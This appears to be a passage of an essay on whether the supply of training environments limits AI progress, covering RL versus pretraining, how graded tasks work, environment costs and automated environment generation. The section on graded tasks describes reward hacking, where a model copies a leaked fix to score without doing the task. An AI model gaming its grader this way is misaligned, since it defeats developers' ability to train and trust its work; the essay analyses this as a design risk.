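Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* (2025) that longer reinforcement learning let models solve problems that the original models failed however many attempts they had. Byrnes was sceptical that this meant a new kind of reasoning. If a solution takes 20 steps in a row and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is far too many to run. If training raises the rate per step to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time. Byrnes would not call that a new solution, because every step was already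 within the model's reach. For someone who needs the problem solved, though, a method that works a third of the time is new. The disagreement is therefore partly about what should count as a new ability, which more pass@k curves won't settle.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled every stage of training, which removed some of the uncertainty about what models had already seen. They trained language models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then on synthetic examples of reasoning, and finally with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made, which counts against the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens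 existing preferences. But the error at the end of pretraining also predicted performance after reinforcement learning well, and models pretrained on more data improved faster. A billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text followed the same pattern.

These results suggest a change to Ngo's picture of the loss landscape, because how favourable the paths are also depends on where training starts. In their own reinforcement learning runs, Yue and colleagues gave the model eight attempts at each problem. If all eight fail, they all score zero and training has no successful attempt to reinforce. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight, while a model that succeeds on 0.1% has a chance of less than 1%. A network with random parameters would practically never succeed. A network trained on web text can therefore learn from a set of graded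 mathematics problems that would be useless for training an untrained network.

### How much comes from imitation

In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), Byrnes argued that large language models owe far more of their ability to imitating human text during pretraining than to reinforcement learning. One way to compare the two stages is to count how many times each doubles the chance of completing a task, with each doubling counted as one bit. In a made-up example, pretraining raises the chance from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.1%, about 322 bits, and reinforcement learning raises it from 0.1% to 90%, about 10 bits.

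The two kinds of training also differ in how much a model can learn from each token. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem in one mathematics competition, and a version from May 2025 used about 23,000. A grade of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so each token in an attempt of that length yields less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Ordinary text provides roughly three bits per token.

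These measures probably understate what reinforcement learning contributes. A commenter pointed out that most of the information from pretraining is facts like which pastry a particular bakery is known for, while general reasoning skills might take up very little information and still matter enormously. Byrnes broadly agreed. He favours the view that pretraining teaches a model reasoning moves, such as backtracking or trying another strategy, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to make each one. An interpretability paper co-written by Neel Nanda of DeepMind supports this view, but Byrnes cautions that it covers older, open models. Another commenter guessed that this view was explaining less and less as companies spent more on reinforcement learning.

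The 2020 argument over transformers looks different now that large language models have produced new mathematical results, including one on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. These results make it hard to maintain that such models can't reason in any ordinary sense. Byrnes still holds that people can figure things out over long periods in a way language models never will, but he calls this an opinion and doesn't defend it in the post. Ngo's plateau, if there was one, came after models began to reason.

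Developers used more than raw web text, however. Byrnes notes that companies still buy data for models to imitate, and thinks much of it is experts' written reasoning. This resembles Ngo's 2020 suggestion that people might mark which passages in GPT-3's corpus contain good reasoning.

### Whether skills carry over to other tasks

A model that reasons well about mathematics may still have learned something specific to mathematics. The experiments by Yue and colleagues provide little evidence on whether this happens. The researchers trained models on 2,000 competition problems and tested them on held-out problems of the same kind and a separate mathematics benchmark. Their visual tests also used mathematics.

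In the position paper *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested a harder kind of transfer by giving language models algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages. Someone who understands an algorithm should be able to express it in unfamiliar notation after learning the rules, but the models' reasoning depended too closely on their training data. Han and colleagues proposed using reinforcement learning on a curriculum of synthetic tasks to teach a model to reason, then transferring that skill to natural language. They assume that suitable tasks exist and that skill at them will transfer, which is what Ngo doubted. Their approach would also give up the advantage of starting from a model that already knows what people have written.

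Commenters under Byrnes's 2026 post disagreed about how well current models apply what they learn from one task to others. One thought that what models learn about controlling their own reasoning seems to carry over to other problems. Another said that training a model on successful solutions to one kind of task usually improved it at that task but changed little in neighbouring ones, so developers ended up trying to cover every task people might want. If the second commenter is right, a model can look general because its training covered so many tasks, and Ngo's worry about unseen tasks still applies to those the training left out.

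### Two readings of the success of text

Ngo mentioned a possible world in which "training on the entire internet provides an easy-path environment". On one reading of the evidence since then, we roughly live in that world. Models trained on the same generic task, predicting text, went from GPT-3's simple sums to new results in mathematics, with reinforcement learning building on what they had learned from text. Developers did not first have to discover which features of an environment produce general ability. Even if such environments are extremely rare, their rarity would not be a bottleneck if developers already have one.

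The other reading is that text worked because general intelligences wrote it. Byrnes contrasts language models with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of accumulated human knowledge of chess and Go through self-play. Reinforcement learning on language models has done nothing comparable. Pretraining absorbs the ideas people have built up, and reinforcement learning then adjusts them. Byrnes argues that mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand the result on the unit distance conjecture using concepts they already had. On this reading, the success of text shows that a model can acquire much of general intelligence by imitating those who have it, but not how often general intelligence would arise in an environment without them.

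The second reading is right about the rarity of suitable environments. The web exists only because general intelligence had already evolved, so it is not an independent example of an environment that leads there, and it is subject to the selection effect that Ngo identified in the human case. XLand is better evidence about rarity because its agents had no human record to imitate, and it weakly favours Ngo. The first reading, however, is right about delay, at least so far. Ngo expected the search for suitable environments to slow progress, but for several years developers made rapid progress using the web, which people had created for other reasons.

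The readings also lead to different expectations about what comes next. If models get most of their ability from imitation, they should be strongest where people have left many examples. Byrnes thinks they do best where a program can also check the answers, as in debugging software. Byrnes knew of no case where a language model had mastered a subject far from anything people had thought about through checkable answers alone.

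Ngo told Hsu that around the time of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, he had begun to expect drastic change within a decade, but that robustness and autonomy now seemed to be taking longer than people had thought. His example was running a company, which requires acting sensibly for months while very intelligent people may be trying to cheat you out of your money. Plenty of text describes this, but a model trained only on that text never has to deal with a swindler who adapts to what it does.

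## Whether the supply of training tasks limits progress, 2020 to 2026

If reading about swindlers doesn't prepare a model to deal with one, developers need tasks that let it practise. Ngo's third claim was that finding or building such tasks would slow progress. A commenter on *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* objected that researchers in 2020 already had more tasks than they could handle. Lack of a simulator had not stopped anyone from solving Go. Researchers struggled to train a single agent to play all 57 games in a standard Atari collection, and more Atari games would not have helped. Text wasn't scarce either, since OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on less than one full pass through its corpus. The commenter found it hard to imagine developers having so much computing power that their main problem was thinking up harder tasks.

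Ngo replied that a queue of unsolved tasks is little evidence of whether better tasks would bring researchers much closer to AGI. As a test, he asked whether people would know what to train on to get much closer to AGI if the field suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. If not, environments would become a bottleneck unless someone worked on them within the decade.

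Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast, which estimates the computation AI needs from biological quantities, mentioned only briefly that datasets and environments might not be ready when the computation was. In a discussion of the forecast, the commenter greghb, who had worked on benchmarks for language systems, thought datasets and environments could easily be a bigger obstacle than computation. In 2020 developers had at least one obvious option, which was to train a bigger GPT-3 on more text, and greghb called this lucky. If text turned out to contain too weak a signal, they would be stuck, and nobody knew what data would be enough. For example, the training text included physics textbooks with answers at the back, and a model that could do the exercises would predict those answers better, but greghb doubted that GPT-3 was learning any physics. Models have since learned to do such exercises, though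 with help from graded problems as well as text.

In the exchange, preserved in *All of greghb's Comments + Replies*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that money can usually buy data. A company spending $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend another $1 billion to hire 2,000 professionals at $500,000 each. greghb suspected selection bias, since the datasets people remember buying are the ones that were easy to make. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra wrote the forecast, agreed that environments could plausibly be a major blocker. But he expected effort to shift to environments if computing power became plentiful and environments were limiting progress. He also thought that most of the challenge in the human environment came from competition, so a simulation might not need to copy the rest.

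Effort did shift, and companies now buy environments in large numbers.

### How a graded task works

In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. The interviewees worked at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build reinforcement learning (RL) environments. In this industry, an RL environment is the set of actions a model can take and the setting those actions affect. A task adds a prompt, which states a goal, and a grader, which scores the attempt.

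A typical coding task starts from a real program as it stood just before someone fixed a bug. The environment contains the code, an operating system and tools for reading, editing and running files. The prompt describes the bug. When the model finishes, the grader runs tests that failed before, which should now pass, and tests that already passed, which should still pass. The second group catches repairs that break something else. The attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

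The model makes many attempts at the same task, and the training algorithm compares them. In a simple version, attempt i out of n gets the weight

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n

where r is the score. If 2 of 64 attempts succeed, the average score is about 0.03. Each success gets a weight of about +0.97 and each failure about −0.03, and training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely.

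The algorithm learns only from the scores. If the environment accidentally includes the program's later history, the model can look up the fix and copy it. That attempt scores 1, so training reinforces looking up the answer. Getting a high score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently ranked resistance to it as the most important quality of a good environment. One founder reported that checking a grader for reward hacking takes "many many iterations". Tests can also miss poor work that isn't cheating, because some solutions that pass are much better engineered than others.

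### What tasks cost

Several interviewees said that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and that a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A replica of a website costs about $20,000. One interviewee estimated about $300,000 for a good replica of a complicated product such as the messaging program Slack. A replica can support hundreds of tasks, so even an expensive one might add only about $1,000 to the cost of each task. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

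Training a model on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimated that a developer spends about $2,400 on computation for each task. Saving a few hundred dollars by using a poorer task could therefore waste several times as much on computation.

Spending on training environments is large but still small compared with computing budgets. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion. These figures come from different companies, and Anthropic is the smaller one, but Barber and Denain still expected computation to cost far more than environments.

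This ratio seems to count against a bottleneck, since a company short of environments could buy many more by spending slightly less on computation. But that would help only if the extra environments were good, and interviewees described quality control as the main limit on scale. Experts were not especially hard to find, but it was harder to manage them, keep them motivated and check that they hadn't had a language model do the work. One founder's company could have earned more revenue if it had been able to make more tasks at the required quality. Another interviewee complained of useless environments that were buggy copies of websites, hastily made with AI. Sellers of environments have an interest in describing good ones as scarce, but researchers at the laboratories reported the same difficulties.

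### Why difficulty matters

A model learns nothing from a task when all its attempts fail, as with the batches of eight that Yue and colleagues used, or when they all succeed, because every weight is then zero. If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, the chance that all of 64 attempts fail is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%. At a success rate of 0.1%, it is 0.999⁶⁴, or about 94%. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

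These numbers give an answer to a version of Ngo's question about how easily training can reach a solution. The difficulty here is more a lack of signal than a local minimum. A change that would improve the model may exist, but 64 failures contain no information about what it is.

Easier tasks can help a model learn a job it almost never completes. Suppose the job needs two skills, and the model manages each 3% of the time. If the skills are independent, it completes the whole job on 0.09% of attempts, and 64 attempts will all fail about 94% of the time. But if each skill has its own task, 64 attempts at a given task will all fail only about 14% of the time. Once training has raised both skills to 50%, the model will complete the whole job a quarter of the time and can learn from it directly. This is presumably why one researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should build on common skills,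 and another wanted a smooth range of difficulty. Some tasks can start at a 0% success rate, because training on the others may make them solvable.

Developers can also use more computation to make up for a poor choice of task. If a model solves a task in 0.1% of attempts, about 3,000 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success. The 2021 forecasting model that included Ngo's hypothesis assumed that hardware and environments were both required and that neither could replace the other. That assumption is too strict for cases like this, but it holds for tasks that a model would solve only once in 10²⁰ attempts.

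### Faster progress or the same trend

*SPADE* (2026), a paper on generating environments, describes a growing consensus that the next advances in training agents will come from scaling environments rather than algorithms. Some people go further and argue that companies have wasted their reinforcement learning on poor environments, so progress will jump when they get good ones.

Ryan Greenblatt rejected this in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt argued that companies had been improving their environments all along, and that this probably accounted for much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. Future improvements would then help keep the trend going. Each advance can look big enough to break the trend from inside a company, but the trend consists of many such advances. Moving people onto environments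 also takes them away from other work that may have been nearly as productive. Greenblatt counted perhaps two advances in about twenty years that had massively broken the trend.

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up* was more hopeful about a jump. Google took over two years to produce a credible rival to the leading chatbots, and the commenter guessed that companies would likewise need until 2026 or 2027 to get good at reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

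Greenblatt expected better environments to matter a lot. A budget of $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. He thought it could make sense to spend roughly as much on making an environment as on training in it. He estimated that training on a hard software task costs $10 to $1,000. A reader of Redwood Research's blog thought this estimate was 10 to 100 times too low, because a developer might run about 10,000 attempts per task instead of Greenblatt's 100 to 1,000. At Greenblatt's price of $0.10 to $1 per attempt, 10,000 attempts would cost $1,000 to $10,000, a range that includes Mechanize's estimate. If the reader is right, companies have even more reason to pay for high-quality environments.

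Progress has sped up since companies turned to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change on one index to April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast as before. These results show that the trend can change, but they don't refute Greenblatt, who had already said that reasoning models probably caused somewhat faster progress than the trend. They also don't separate the effect of better tasks from the effect of using more computation to train on them.

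Greenblatt's view is closer to Ngo's than it first appears, because he thinks progress would have slowed without a continuing supply of such advances. If better environments are a substantial part of that supply, running short of them would slow progress, even if finding more of them never produces a jump in progress.

### AI systems that build environments

Human labour limits the supply of training environments less if AI systems can build them. In 2025, Greenblatt doubted that AI systems could soon build high-quality environments mostly on their own. He guessed that engineers take a few days to make a new class of environments, and that models might reliably do work of that length in about three years. By 2026, AI systems were already building simpler environments in bulk.

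*Agent World Model* (2026) describes a pipeline that turned 100 scenario names into 1,000 working environments and 10,000 tasks. Each environment keeps its state in a database, so a program can check what an agent changed. Over 85% of the generated material worked at the first attempt, and repairs took little more than one round on average. A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), describes Scale-SWE, which divides the work of creating coding tasks among three AI agents. One builds the environment, another writes the tests, and the third writes the problem description. A different system has agents break working computer set-ups to generate errors for others to repair.

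Generating environments automatically is cheap. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), several methods each drafted about 200 tasks and used 2.3 to 2.9 million input and output tokens to produce 100 verified environments. Even at $20 per million tokens, that would be less than 60 cents per environment, whereas most of the tasks that Barber and Denain's interviewees described cost at least $200. This comparison overstates the advantage of automated generation, because the high price of the expensive tasks often reflects the human expertise in them.

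Several experiments found that models learn something useful from synthetic tasks. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 synthetic problems spread across four kinds of environment. After the synthetic training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model did better on mathematics benchmarks and solved more programming problems when given ten attempts at each. The gain on mathematics is modest evidence that training in varied environments helps skills carry over to other tasks.

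How well environments match a model's abilities matters, as well as how varied they are. *EnvHarness* (2026) compared up to 300 environments from each of three sources on a software benchmark. Environments aimed at the limits of what the model could already do helped more than unmodified ones or ones from a generator that ignored the model's abilities. The model's parameters stayed fixed in this comparison, and it instead gained a set of written skills to consult. *SPADE* applies a similar idea to training, with an environment designer that learns alongside the agent and adjusts the tasks as the agent improves. This resembles the hide-and-seek experiment, in which each team's progress gave the other a new problem, except that the designer can write new environments in code.

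Other methods get more out of existing environments. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes repeatedly making environments harder without changing the core goal. The changes lowered the success rates of six models on three benchmarks. Training on recorded attempts in the harder versions also improved three models more than training on attempts in the originals. *State2State* (2026) does not need human-written tasks. An agent explores, and the states it finds become goals it must learn to reach, so the environment itself can confirm success. This generally improved performance in simulated household and science settings, and made later training on human-written tasks more effective.

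More environments bring diminishing returns, however. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that gains are log-linear in the number of environments, meaning each doubling adds about the same amount, and that they level off quickly without diversity. If each doubling added 2 points to a benchmark score, going from 100 environments to 1,600 would add 8 points, and gaining another 8 would require a total of 25,600 environments.

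Most of these systems produce more tasks of kinds that people had already thought of, in settings where a program can check the result. The same reader of Redwood Research's blog asked how an environment could capture all the complexity of jobs that involve real people over long periods, and none of these experiments shows how. They do show that developers can cheaply produce many variations on coding, tool use and text-based simulations, and can tune their difficulty. But Ngo worried about finding the *kinds* of task that lead to general ability, and automation has helped much less with that.

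### Data as algorithmic progress

Ngo contrasted environments with computing power and algorithms. But estimates of algorithmic progress often count anything that gets more ability out of the same computation, including better data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how much of the gain in training efficiency from 2019 to 2025 came from better data and how much from better recipes for building and training models. For each year, they took a public collection of text and a published recipe. They then trained models on different combinations, such as an old recipe with new text, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data cut the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Spread evenly over six years, these are efficiency gains of about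 51% a year from data and 24% from recipes.

On these figures, much of what people called algorithmic progress in pretraining was progress in what Ngo called environments. That supports his view that environments matter more than they appear to, but it counts somewhat against his prediction of delay, because data improved faster than models did. The experiment was small, with the largest runs using 10¹⁹ operations, and the gains came from collecting and filtering text better, which is very different from inventing a new kind of task.

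Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also compared models' pretraining losses with their scores on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had similar losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. These gains came from something other than better text prediction, most likely reinforcement learning after pretraining. But reinforcement learning needs tasks, computation and a training method, and the scores aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

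The contributions may not be separable even in principle, because developers use computation to find out which data and tasks work. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

software progress ∝ (labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵

Labour in the model includes work by AI systems. Doubling labour alone raises progress by about 46%, and doubling computation alone by about 37%. Training environments are not an input. If it is correct to leave them out, researchers produce environments using labour and experiments, and a shortage of good environments is partly a shortage of labour and experiments.

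Environments still do not stay useful for as long as other algorithmic improvements. Greenblatt expects that, for models several years later, advances in making training data will be less useful than other kinds of algorithmic progress. A better optimiser can remain useful for the next model, but one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once a model solves it about 70% of the time. Developers therefore have to keep replacing their tasks with harder ones, which fewer people can write with each generation of models.
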